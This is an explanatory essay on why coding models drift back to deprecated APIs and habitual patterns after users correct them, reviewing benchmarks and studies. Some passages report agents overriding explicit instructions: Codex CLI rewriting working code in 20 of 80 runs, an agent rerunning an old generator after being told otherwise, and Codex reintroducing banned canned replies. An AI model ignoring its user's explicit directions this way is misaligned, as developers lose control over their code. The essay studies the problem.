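# Why coding models return to old habits after being corrected

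## What happens when a coding model is corrected

A coding model is a language model that writes and edits software. Its users spend much of their time correcting it, for example by telling it to stop calling an outdated function, avoid a library it usually picks, follow the project's formatting, or test against the real database. The model usually complies, but sometimes it later goes back to the old pattern even though the instruction is still in its context. This is called *reversion*, and researchers and toolmakers disagree about what causes it.

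Suppose a developer is moving a Python service to version 3.12, and the code timestamps its records with `datetime.utcnow()`. Python's maintainers deprecated that function in 3.12, marking it for later removal, because it returns a time with no time zone attached. Simon Willison's *Fixes for datetime UTC warnings in Python* (2023) gives the recommended replacement, `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`. The developer tells the model to use the new call and never the old one. The model complies at first, but around the twentieth file it writes a small logging module that uses `utcnow()` again. The old call still runs and only prints a warning, like those Willison found in a test suite's output, so the tests pass and the developer may not catch the call in review.

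That session is made up, but Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a real one that went worse. A team was about to replace the old generator for SharePoint projects with a new command-line tool and wanted to know whether coding agents would use it. (A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps.) The agent used the old generator. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, it treated the request as loosely worded and ran the old generator again.

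Coding models often do follow written instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) set up projects in which the instruction file (a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that an agent loads at the start of a session) contradicted the existing code. Unless the prompt included an extra sentence on following the code, Claude Code matched the code in only 7.5% of choices and Codex CLI in 0.8%. Codex CLI also rewrote working code to fit the stale file in 20 of 80 runs. The instructions conflicted with the project's code rather than with a habit from training, so the result doesn't apply directly to corrected habits, but it is a reason not to assume that models simply ignore instructions.

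### Weights, context and the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training that stay the same throughout a session, and the knowledge stored in them is called *parametric knowledge*. The *context* is the text the model can read while it answers, including instructions, documentation, earlier turns and project code.

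A correction, meaning a statement that some pattern is wrong or unwanted here, exists only in the context, because nothing the developer types changes the weights. The model's learned tendency to write `utcnow()` is therefore as strong after the correction as before, and the correction has to outweigh it every time the model reaches a line that needs the current time.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) test this in *That's Deprecated!* by first giving a model a programming problem with no further context. They treat whatever it writes as its parametric knowledge, right or wrong. Then they tell the model that a function from its solution is deprecated and pose the problem again. This creates a *context-memory conflict*, in which the context contradicts the parametric knowledge. If the model still uses the function, they class the answer as parametric, which is the minimal form of reversion.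 In a variant, they also name a replacement, and some answers contain both the old function and the new one, so a model can follow a correction and revert in the same piece of code.

Chance also affects whether a model uses an outdated call. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows five completions of the same unfinished code, all generated from identical context, which checks whether an object is close enough to its goal position. One used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its successor `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other calls such as `torch.isclose`. A developer who saw only one of the first two completions would conclude that the model knows the current API (the functions, with their names and parameters, through which code uses a library) or that it doesn't, depending on which one they saw.

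### A strong correction can still fail

The probability a model gives to a pattern before the context has any bearing on it is the *prior*. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a simple rule for how prior and context combine, taken from Bayesian statistics:

log(odds after reading the context) = log(prior odds) + log(strength of the evidence in the context)

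Evidence in the context adds to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds. Suppose the odds are 50 to 1 that an uncorrected model writes `utcnow()` rather than the new call, so it writes the old call about 98% of the time. If a strong correction from the developer multiplies the odds of the new call by 1,000, those odds become 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1. The model then writes the old call once in 21 times, or about 4.8% of the time.

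For a single line of code that looks like success. But a migration has many such lines. If the model has to write the current time in 40 places and each is a separate draw, the chance that it gets all 40 right is (20/21)^40, about 14%. The chance of at least one reversion is about 86%, and on average the first one arrives at the 21st call. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how steeply the result depends on the strength of the correction:

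| The correction multiplies the odds of the new call by | Odds for the new call | Old call appears | At least one reversion in 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 1 | 33% | almost certain |
| 1,000 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 200 to 1 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 0.05% | 2% |

A correction can work on nearly every line and still leave some reversions in the project. To bring the chance of any reversion in 40 calls below 5%, the correction would have to multiply the odds that the model follows it on each call by about 39,000.

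The table treats each call as independent, which is a simplification. On the Bayesian account, every example in the context is also evidence, so twenty files of correct calls should make a reversion in the twenty-first less likely, while one old call that slips through, or a project already full of them, makes it more likely. Real reversions therefore probably cluster more than the table implies. The odds also vary across the code, since a logging module may resemble thousands of old logging modules in the training text and a payment form may not. This variation matters most when an agent runs with randomness turned off and always picks the most likely token. At constant odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct call, such an agent would never revert, so if it does, the old call had become the most likely choice at that line.

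Bigelow and colleagues tested the rule mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, and checked it on two others of similar size. In most of the tasks, the model answered yes-or-no questions in the manner of a given personality after seeing up to 128 worked examples. The fitted rule predicted held-out behaviour very closely (a correlation of 0.98). As examples accumulated, the probability of the new behaviour followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, and each further example added a little less evidence than the one before. None of the tests involved code or a one-line instruction, so applying the rule to "don't use `utcnow()`" is an assumption, though a natural one.

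### Lost and ambiguous corrections

From the developer's chair, two other failures look just like reversion.

One reason a coding model returns to an old habit is that the correction is no longer in its context. A model can take in only so much text, and long sessions run into the limit. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, explains in its documentation that the agent then "compacts" the session, replacing the conversation with a summary. The CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder survives because Claude Code reads it from disk again. A rule that the developer only typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it. Rules that load alongside particular files drop out until the agent touches a matching file. A correction inside a *skill*, a package of instructions that an agent loads only when it judges it relevant, may never enter the context at all. Claude Code's `/context`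 command lists the instruction files that loaded, so a developer can check whether a correction was missing before concluding that the model ignored it.

In real cases, it takes care to tell reversion from context loss. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (Pant, 2025) describes a session in which an agent was converting a large codebase from callbacks to async/await, one of two common ways to write JavaScript that waits for a result. The agent followed the rule through dozens of files before the system compacted the long conversation. At Pant's request, it then wrote the rule correctly into CLAUDE.md, but it converted the last batch of files to `.then()` chains, which the rule excluded. Pant attributes this to compaction, and the summary may well have blurred the rule. But the switch to `.then()` looks more like reversion than loss, because the agent had just written out the rule, which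 was still in its context unless a second compaction followed.

A model can also appear to relapse when it can read the correction but the correction doesn't settle the case. Suppose a developer finds a test that replaces the payment service with a stand-in and writes "don't mock this". The instruction could cover that one test, every test of payments, or the whole project. If the agent mocks something else an hour later, the developer sees a relapse, but the agent may have only taken the narrower reading. *TellOnce* (2026), which describes a system for turning developers' corrections into lasting rules, argues that an agent needs criteria for when a preference applies and a way to check it, as well as the preference itself. Anthropic similarly recommends specific wording in instruction files, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly", and warns that Claude may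 pick arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 real sessions, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use separate labels for lost context, underspecified instructions and "default-driven override", where the agent follows a reasonable default instead of an explicit constraint (about 2% of the causes they assigned). A large leftover label covers instructions that the agent clearly received but didn't follow. Reversions could fall under either of these last two labels. In one default-driven case, an agent joined commands with `&&`, as the Bash shell allows, on a machine running PowerShell, which rejected it. Nobody had corrected the agent yet, so this habit would have become a reversion only if the agent had used `&&` again after the error. Even people find it hard to identify causes from a transcript, and the two human annotators gave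 matching cause labels in only 65% of the episodes they both coded.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?*, a user with a project of some 900,000 lines described telling Codex more than 20 times not to build fixed, canned replies into the product. The rule was also in the project's agent guidance. Codex would restate the rule correctly and then bring canned replies back under names like "fallback handling". This sounds like reversion, though missing guidance or an unclear rule could also have contributed. Other users asked which documents the agent had actually loaded, and it is debatable whether a fallback message counts as a canned reply.

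### Four habits

Complaints about reversion tend to concern deprecated APIs, choices of library or tool, and default style. Deprecated APIs, such as `utcnow()`, are the plainest case. With libraries and tools, the model uses the one it knows although the project uses another. Default style covers naming, formatting, comments and the choice between async/await and `.then()`. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one developer's rules for agents, reports an example from outside code in which an agent put an em-dash in a cover letter although its prompt forbade them, a rule that was clear and easy to check. The developer eventually added an automatic check that blocks letters containing em-dashes.

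The fourth habit is using mocks in tests. A mock stands in for a real dependency, such as a database, while a test runs. Mocks make tests fast and easy to pass, but they can hide failures that would occur with the real dependency. That is why some developers ban them, and why research on mocking is relevant to what training rewards.

A deprecated call can be a factual error, because the library may have changed after the model learned it. The other three are mostly choices between options that both work, where only the developer's preference decides. These categories can overlap. In one of Microsoft's evaluations, the agent considered in its reasoning trace that a new standalone tool might exist, found too little to confirm it and settled on the old one, so what looked like a preference was partly a factual mistake. Conversely, a model trained well after 2023 has very likely seen the notice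 about `utcnow()` along with years of code that uses it, so ignorance is a weak explanation when that model writes the old call.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the old pattern is too strong in the weights for a correction to last, which Microsoft calls "training data gravity". For example, the training data may include ten years of tutorials for the old tool and only six months of material on the new one. If so, the same correction should be far more likely to last when the old pattern was rare in the training text than when it was common.

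A competing explanation is that the correction is too weak, such as a passing remark or a one-line notice. If so, the same model with the same habit should revert much less when the correction is fuller. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) makes this comparison by giving models either a short notice that a function has changed or that notice plus the full documentation.

The remaining explanation is that post-training turned the habit into a preference. Post-training is the stage after initial training on text, when developers shape a model with examples, human preferences or rewards for results such as passing tests. If this explanation is right, a model should revert even when it has learned the alternative and can state the rule, and two models with the same initial training but different post-training should revert at different rates.

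## First view: the old pattern is too strong in the model's memory

The argument for blaming the model's weights starts with the training data. In a Microsoft post on "training data gravity", developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz treats an agent's choice of an outdated tool as a reasonable inference. The agent's confidence in a tool depends on how much material about it the training data held, not on how recent that material is. He expects the same problem wherever a new way of working replaces an established one, as when React, a library for building web interfaces, moved from class components to hooks.

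The new tool's name can make this worse. If it reads like a description, such as "the v2 CLI" (command-line interface), the model treats it as another way of referring to the tool it already knows. That would explain why the agent in the SharePoint case treated an explicit request for the new tool as loose wording. According to Microsoft, distinctive names avoid the problem, and nobody confuses the build tool Vite with its older rival webpack. But Microsoft's post also lists the move from webpack to Vite among the affected transitions, so presumably a model can tell two tools apart and still default to the older one. The post doesn't report how many runs the testers made or how many failed.

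Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, gave a similar account in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT-like chatbot. He said coding models had been little help because they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". His main example was training on eight graphics processors, which have to combine their results at every step. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a standard component for this called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy had written his own routine instead, and the models kept trying to get him to use the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't want and used deprecated APIs.

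Karpathy didn't say whether he had told the models to leave the standard component out, so they may have misread unusual code rather than reverted after a correction. His later post from January 2026, quoted in a Hacker News thread by bigwheels (2026), comes closer to showing reversion. He wrote that agents still overcomplicated code and left dead code behind despite his few simple attempts to stop this through CLAUDE.md, though he also called them a huge net improvement. When he asked whether a 1,000-line construction could be simpler, the model would agree and immediately cut it to 100 lines, so it could evidently write the simpler version but didn't do so by default.

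In the interview with Patel, Karpathy compared a model's weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. According to Patel, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per token of training text, but it holds about 320 kilobytes of internal state for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. If the context is so much more accessible, it is unclear why a correction there would ever fail to override an old pattern in the weights. The usual explanation is that although one forum post leaves almost no trace in the weights, ten thousand posts that all use the same function leave a strong one.

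### Why old code outnumbers new

When a function is deprecated after ten years of correct use, most of the code that calls it stays online. Developers are slow to update this code, partly because deprecated calls usually keep working for a while. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated API uses. New projects also add outdated code, because many of them require an old version of a library. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of about 70,000 files in which public Python projects list the libraries they need, many specified versions several years old.

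The training text also rarely shows which library version a piece of code was written for. PyTorch's function for solving least-squares problems was `torch.gels()` until August 2019, when the maintainers deprecated it in favour of `torch.lstsq()`. In June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq()` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. A model trained today has probably seen all three. The file that contains the call seldom names the PyTorch version. If the project recorded the version at all, it is usually in a separate file. Training compresses all this code into a single set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions separate.

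A small calculation shows why this favours the more common form. In initial training, the model receives a penalty at each token equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in files resembling the current one, the old call appears *a* times and the new call *b* times. If the model gives the old call probability *p* and the new call 1 − *p*, the total penalty is

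−*a* log(*p*) − *b* log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). The model does best by matching the frequencies, so its prior odds for the old call are *a* to *b*. If 98 such files use `utcnow()` and two use its replacement, the odds are 49 to 1. The date of each file doesn't appear in the formula, and a deprecation notice is one more document to predict, with no power to cancel the earlier ones. Real models only approximate these frequencies, and post-training changes them further.

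The phrase "in files resembling the current one" matters because a new call can be more common than the old one across the training text and still be rare in code that looks old. The strength of a habit therefore depends on where in the project the model is writing.

### Deprecated calls in 2024

Wang and colleagues ran the first study of how often code-completion models use deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, then searched public code for functions that used one or the other, finding 9,022 outdated examples and 19,103 up-to-date ones. They cut each example off just before the relevant call and asked seven models to continue it. Six were small open models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the seventh was GPT-3.5. All seven are weak by today's standards, so the pattern the study found is more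 useful than its exact rates.

Only 9% to 23% of completions used either the deprecated function or its replacement. Wang and colleagues calculated their main figure from those completions, in which the models chose the deprecated function 25% to 38% of the time.

The models used the deprecated function in 70% to 90% of the relevant completions after outdated code, but in 9% to 18% after up-to-date code. The researchers also measured the probability that each of the six open models gave to the deprecated name and its replacement. The deprecated name was more likely after outdated code, and the replacement was more likely after up-to-date code. The models had learned both forms, and which one they used depended on the surrounding code.

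These figures suggest how a correction could hold for a whole session and then fail in one file. CodeLlama-7b used the deprecated function 12% of the time after up-to-date code and 87% of the time after outdated code, about a 48-fold difference in the odds. Suppose a correction brings the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the new call in modern-looking code. If old-looking code divides those odds by 48, they fall to about 0.4 to 1, and the model uses the old call 71% of the time. The factor of 48 is a rough guide, because the two sets of examples contain different mixes of functions and the rates count completions rather than measure probabilities at a single line. Still, an effect of this kind would fit the hypothetical `utcnow()` session, in which the model reverted in a logging module.

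Old code does not always outnumber new code. In this sample, the replacements were about twice as common as the deprecated functions. Deprecated functions made up 32% of the sample, and the models used them at rates of 25% to 38%. These figures were almost certain to be similar because the prompts came from the same sample and the models mostly followed the surrounding code. The similarity would be consistent with frequency matching, but it is therefore weak evidence for it.

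Comparing libraries offers another check. The first column of figures below is calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts. The second is their measure of how similar the code around old calls is to the code around new ones, based on the share of variable and function names that appear in both.

| Library | Outdated share of the sample | Similarity of surroundings | Deprecated calls by the models |
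|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 0.09 | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | 0.06 | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | 0.08 | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 0.05 | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 0.13 | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | 0.06 | under 20% |
| pandas | 50% | 0.19 | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 0.67 | 40–100% |

Frequency explains part of this, but SciPy and scikit-learn don't fit. SciPy has the smallest share of outdated code but a fairly high rate of deprecated calls, while scikit-learn has plenty of outdated code and a low rate. Similarity explains both better, but it explains seaborn worse. Wang and colleagues give a plausible explanation for its effect. When PyTorch moved its linear algebra functions from `torch` to `torch.linalg`, many of them kept the same parameters and uses, so the surrounding code doesn't show which name is current. With only eight libraries and such wide ranges, it's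 hard to say much more.

Wang and colleagues also tried two fixes on cases where the model had used a deprecated function even though the surrounding code was up to date. The first deletes the deprecated name and everything after it, inserts the replacement's name, and lets the model continue. This worked in 85% to nearly 100% of cases. It can fail when the model's continuation doesn't fit the inserted name. For example, after the program had inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, one model continued with `_meta_graph_def(...)`, which produced a function that doesn't exist.

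The second fix, which is a correction in the sense used here, adds a comment to the code telling the model to use the replacement instead of the deprecated function, then prompts the model for the line again. The success rate ranged from 26% for the smallest model to 97% for GPT-3.5. CodeLlama-7b, which had been sensitive to the surrounding code, switched to the replacement 95.5% of the time.

That's a good result for corrections, but the conditions were easy. The comment came right before the line in question and named the replacement, and the surrounding code already favoured the new form. The researchers didn't try the fix after outdated code, where the habit was strongest, because they needed examples with a known correct line for comparison. A model that switched to the right function could also still use it incorrectly. Only 20.5% of GPT-3.5's corrected lines matched the original developer's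 line, although some of the others may have been valid alternatives.

### LibEvoBench and the version problem

Cipollone and colleagues tested much stronger models on the related problem of writing code for one particular version of a library. They recorded which public functions existed, and which parameters each one accepted, in a total of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. A function is *stable* if it stayed the same in all the versions covered and *evolving* if the maintainers added, removed or changed it. Evolving functions made up 33% to 71% of each library. Because the records cover every version, a program can grade each of the roughly 124,000 test items and identify the kind of mistake the model made.

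The benchmark has three tasks. In API Calling, the model fills in a missing call in real code from a public project. In API Identification, it gets a description of a function and the module it belongs to, and has to name the function. In Signature Recall, it gets a function's name and a library version, and has to list the parameters from memory. The API Calling task comes in four levels, which vary what the model is told:

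| Level | What the prompt contains | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The surrounding code | The function |
| L1 | The code and a description of the function, with its name removed | The function |
| L2 | The same, plus a line giving the required library version | The function |
| L3 | The function's name and the library version | The parameters |

All 13 models did worse on evolving functions than on stable ones. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4, and the weakest model, Qwen3.5 35B, scored 63.3 and 54.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are far ahead of anything in the 2024 study. Scores on stable functions hardly changed from one library version to the next, while scores on evolving functions got worse towards the most recent releases. The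 researchers found the same pattern when they tested three of the models on three other Python libraries, Django, Transformers and aiohttp.

They also combine the results into a single Software Evolution Understanding Score. For each library and task it takes

mean of 2*SE*/(*S* + *E*) − 0.5 × (standard deviation of *E*) − 0.5 × *A*

where *S* and *E* are the scores on stable and evolving functions in each version and *A* is the rate of anachronistic errors, meaning answers that would be right for a different version. The first term is a harmonic mean, so a model can't make up for poor results on evolving functions with excellent ones on stable functions. The second penalises models that know some versions much better than others. GPT-5.4 comes out slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, at 86.0 to 85.1, mainly because its scores vary less between versions.

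Adding a description of the function to the prompt (L0 to L1) raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points in every model, but then adding the required version (L1 to L2) produced no measurable gain. On PyTorch's evolving functions, for example, Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.2% without the version line and 77.1% with it, and GPT-5.1 went from 66.6% to 67.8%. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models are "version-oblivious", meaning that they adjust their answers when given the version line but lack the knowledge to adjust them correctly.

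I'd be careful with that comparison, because the two additions do different jobs.

The description identifies the function the developer wants, while the version line only helps a model that remembers what changed and when. The version line also had little to fix at this level. GPT-5.5 named a function missing from the requested version in only 0.4% of its L2 answers on PyTorch's evolving functions. In most of their mistakes, most models named either a different real function from the same library or one that never existed. The version line could still have steered models from an older function that works to the newer one the project used, but it didn't.

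Anachronistic errors are much more common with parameters. In Signature Recall, they generally made up 6% to 14% of the parameters that models listed for functions whose parameters had changed. These errors include parameters from both earlier and later releases, so they show that models confuse versions, but not necessarily that they prefer old ones.

### No reason to look it up

Cipollone and colleagues argue that a coding agent writes hundreds of calls in a single pass and checks the documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If a function has changed and the model hasn't learned of the change, it detects no gap and writes the familiar call. That call often still runs in the new version, so no error message or automatic check flags it afterwards.

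One of their experiments supports this. They gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and time to reason, then ran it on 16,444 PyTorch items that each stated the required version. It never used the tool. But the instructions told the model to output only the missing code and "nothing else", which may have discouraged it from searching. An agent in a real project might behave differently if it had no such instruction and had a test suite to run.

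The researchers ran their main tests without any reasoning before the answer, arguing that models choose most function calls without deliberating. When they repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning turned on, scores rose, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened towards the newest releases. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points, compared with 7.5 to 24.8 without reasoning. For Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 4.7 to 10.9 points, compared with 5.6 to 11.5. The version line raised scores on evolving functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points in the three models tested, a little more than it did without reasoning.

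Models' difficulty with the newest releases can't be explained entirely by those releases coming out too late for the models to learn them. The training data of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 extends past every release in the benchmark, yet all three do worse on evolving functions, and increasingly so towards the newest versions. For models whose training data ends partway through the releases, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it. Cipollone and colleagues think the scores depend on how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training. This is the frequency argument again, and it fits the results well, but they infer it from the pattern of scores. They couldn't count the code because they had no access to the commercial models' training data.

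### Common rather than old

If frequency is what matters, models should also struggle when a project needs a version *older* than the common one. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, provide some evidence that they do. They ran models' code for 316 programming tasks in two environments, one with older library versions and one with newer versions. Without any information about versions, GPT-OSS-120B passed 26.7% of tasks at the first attempt in the older environment and 36.8% in the newer one. The other two models showed similar gaps. Some tasks may be harder with older libraries, but a general pull towards old code would not easily explain the result. A pull towards the most common form, which is often an old one, explains it better.

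Le-Anh and colleagues also tested a prompt that gave only the library's name and version. Compared with giving no information, this changed the pass rate by −0.7 to +3.8 percentage points, with the largest gain for Kimi-K2.5 in the older environment. So a version number can help, but its effect is small.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) sets 328 problems that each name a library version, and tests the answers by running them against that version. It deliberately uses versions that most of the models would have seen in training. The largest commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a plot with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library and used the deprecated parameter `bw` instead of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Retrieving the relevant documentation raised the best score to 59.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4. Showing models the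 error from a failed test helped more, and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 44.2% to 70.4%. The models date from 2025 and earlier, and their scores aren't reversion rates, because an answer can fail for reasons unrelated to the version.

### From recall to correction

Most of this evidence concerns what a model writes before anyone corrects it. To use a line like `torch==2.3`, the model must remember what changed, whereas a correction like "use `torch.linalg.norm`, never `torch.norm`" supplies the answer. A model could therefore make almost no use of version numbers and still follow corrections well, as GPT-3.5 did when Wang and colleagues inserted their comment.

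The argument that a model has no reason to look things up also explains only the first use of `utcnow()`. Once the developer has named the function and its replacement, the model has the information it lacked, so missing information can't explain why the old call returns twenty files later. The frequency argument can explain the return, because a file that looks old can make the old call more likely again.

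None of these studies compares how often models revert to common versus rare old patterns after the same correction. Their results make it likely that common patterns are harder to correct, but don't show how much harder, or whether the difference is large enough to matter in a session with a clear correction.

Under Bigelow and colleagues' rule, a strong enough correction outweighs any finite prior, so a habit can be too strong only relative to a particular correction. Microsoft seems to accept this. It advises the makers of new tools to give agents the exact command, the correct parameters and an explicit statement that the old tool is deprecated, because information in the context "overrides training data".

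## Second view: the correction reaches the model in too weak a form

Microsoft's advice to toolmakers assumes that information in the context can override training data. If so, a model that goes back to `utcnow()` may have received a poor correction. On this view, models follow a correction if it contains everything they need, nothing else in the context contradicts it, and they have read it before they write the line. Many real corrections don't meet these conditions. "We don't use `utcnow()` anymore" doesn't name a replacement, the project may still be full of old calls, and the details may be in a document that the agent never opens.

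The oldest evidence comes from question answering, where researchers set written passages against models' memories before coding agents existed.

### Swapped names and coherent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage, and asked again. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage described the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered one replaced Germany with Taiwan. The model still answered "Germany".

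They mainly tested T5, an early text-generating model from Google, which they trained on a public set of questions. When given altered passages, it rarely chose the new name more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version they trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. The remaining answers matched neither name.

How much the model relied on a passage depended on how the model was trained. When the training passages often lacked the answer, it learned to ignore them. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the model largely stopped returning to the original answer. Among answers that matched either the original name or its replacement, the original's share fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set. Whether a correction is too weak can therefore depend on the model receiving it.

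Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were just bad evidence. Their example is a sentence saying that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Only the city's name had been changed, and the rest of the sentence still supported the old answer.

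So the researchers built better evidence. They asked each of eight models a question without giving it a passage, and had it write its answer with some background. Then they picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text. In the test, the model chose between its original answer, the new one and "uncertain".

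With swapped names, the models often kept their original answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. With coherent passages, they mostly switched. When two passages contradicted the original answer and none supported it, ChatGPT kept that answer in 3.7% of the cases where it committed to either one, and GPT-4 in 8.9%. (These figures are for questions about people, places and works.)

Much of this effect disappeared when Xie and colleagues added one passage supporting the model's original answer. ChatGPT then kept that answer in 30.0% of cases and GPT-4 in 50.3%, although two passages still contradicted it. The added passage multiplied the odds of keeping the original answer by about 11 for ChatGPT and 10 for GPT-4.

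Old code in a project probably acts like that extra passage. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that models chose deprecated functions when the preceding code was outdated. A correction could therefore weaken during a session as the agent opens more old files.

The order of the evidence also mattered, but its effect varied by model. PaLM2 kept its original answer in 38.6% of cases when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came last, so it favoured the most recent passage. A small Llama 2 model did the same. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, and order had little effect on GPT-4. For a model like PaLM2, a correction followed by several old files would be close to the worst arrangement.

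These results come from trivia questions and 2023 models, so they may not carry over to coding models today. The coherent passages also added supporting detail as well as removing the clues left by swapping names, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. The strength of the memory still mattered when the passages were coherent. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its original answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects, more often than on obscure ones, as we would expect under the first view.

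### A short notice and the full documentation

*When LLMs Lag Behind* makes a similar comparison with code, using 270 changes to functions in Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas. The maintainers had deprecated or removed a function that had a recommended alternative in 45 cases, modified a function (for example, by changing its parameters) in 128, and added a new one in 97. The changes came from versions released after December 2023, later than the training data of the 11 models tested.

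Each model had to write a short, self-contained program demonstrating the changed function. One version of the prompt contained only a notice, such as that `scipy.histogram` had been removed and `numpy.histogram` should be used instead. The other also included the function's documentation, with its parameters and usage notes.

The researchers measured the share of programs that used the update at all, even incorrectly (the *adoption rate*), and the share of those programs that ran in the right version of the library (the *executable rate*). They also tested prompting the model to reason first and check its own code afterwards.

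| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Programs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Notice and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The last row and last column are calculated from the paper's detailed results. The last column isn't exactly the product of the two rates, because it counts individual programs, while the rates are averages across models and kinds of change.

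Deprecations are the closest match to a developer's correction, and there the documentation made an even bigger difference. The models used the recommended alternative 59% of the time when given only the deprecation notice, and 95% when also given the documentation. CodeLlama-13B went from 16% to 89%, and GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the test, went from 89% to 100%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the fuller correction mostly overcame any tendency to use the old functions.

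That is good evidence for the second view, but documentation gives the model new information as well as making the correction longer and more prominent. The researchers think that models given only the notice often failed to identify the replacement. A developer who writes "use `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, never `utcnow()`" has already named the replacement, and most current models have learned the call anyway. Three pages of `datetime` documentation would probably help much less in that case than these figures suggest.

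Asking for reasoning before the code added little. The self-check helped more, mostly by getting more programs to run. Together, the two raised the executable rate by 11.33% in relative terms, or about 7.5 percentage points. CodeLlama-13B gained the most, with its executable rate on modified functions rising from 14% to 64%.

For deprecations, the checklist required the model to verify that the old function did not appear, that the new one had all its required parameters and that the code contained no invented arguments, and to rewrite the program if any check failed. The checklist also repeated the correction at the end of the prompt, close to where the answer begins. Some of the gain may come from this repetition rather than the checking, and the study did not test the two separately.

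### How many of the failures were reversions?

*When LLMs Lag Behind* concludes that outdated patterns persist even when the prompt describes the update. Its failure counts suggest that this happens, but fairly rarely. Under the best prompt, 195 of the 2,970 programs did not use the update. Of those, 16.4% used only the old function, which is 32 programs, or about 1% of the total.

Another 12.3% of the 195 mixed old and new usage. The largest group, 82 programs or 42.1%, did not use the update at all, and some of these applied the new name to old code. When asked to demonstrate NumPy's new function `unique_values`, for instance, GPT-4o mini called the familiar `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. If all three groups count as reversions, the total is 138, or 4.6%.

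Even that might be too low, because adoption required only partial use, so a program that called both functions could count as having adopted the update. Some of the programs that adopted the update and then crashed may also have used old parameters. Of the 781 crashes, 26.6% involved wrong parameters, a label that covers both outdated and invented arguments. Nearly half (47.9%) were unrelated to the update.

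The small percentages are also uncertain because another model, GPT-5 mini, did the grading. Its grades differed from those of human graders on 8.6% of a sample of 1,000 programs, which is more than the 6.6% of cases in which it found no adoption. The true rate of pure reversion could easily be double the estimate or half of it.

By the paper's adoption rates, about 173 of the 195 failures concerned modified functions and only three concerned deprecated ones. A new function name in the prompt is a clear signal, but when the name stays the same and one parameter changes, the model can write the familiar call and appear to have followed the instruction. A correction such as "keep using `fetch_user`, but pass the ID as a string now" may therefore fail more often than a ban on a function. Developers should probably show the model the whole corrected call.

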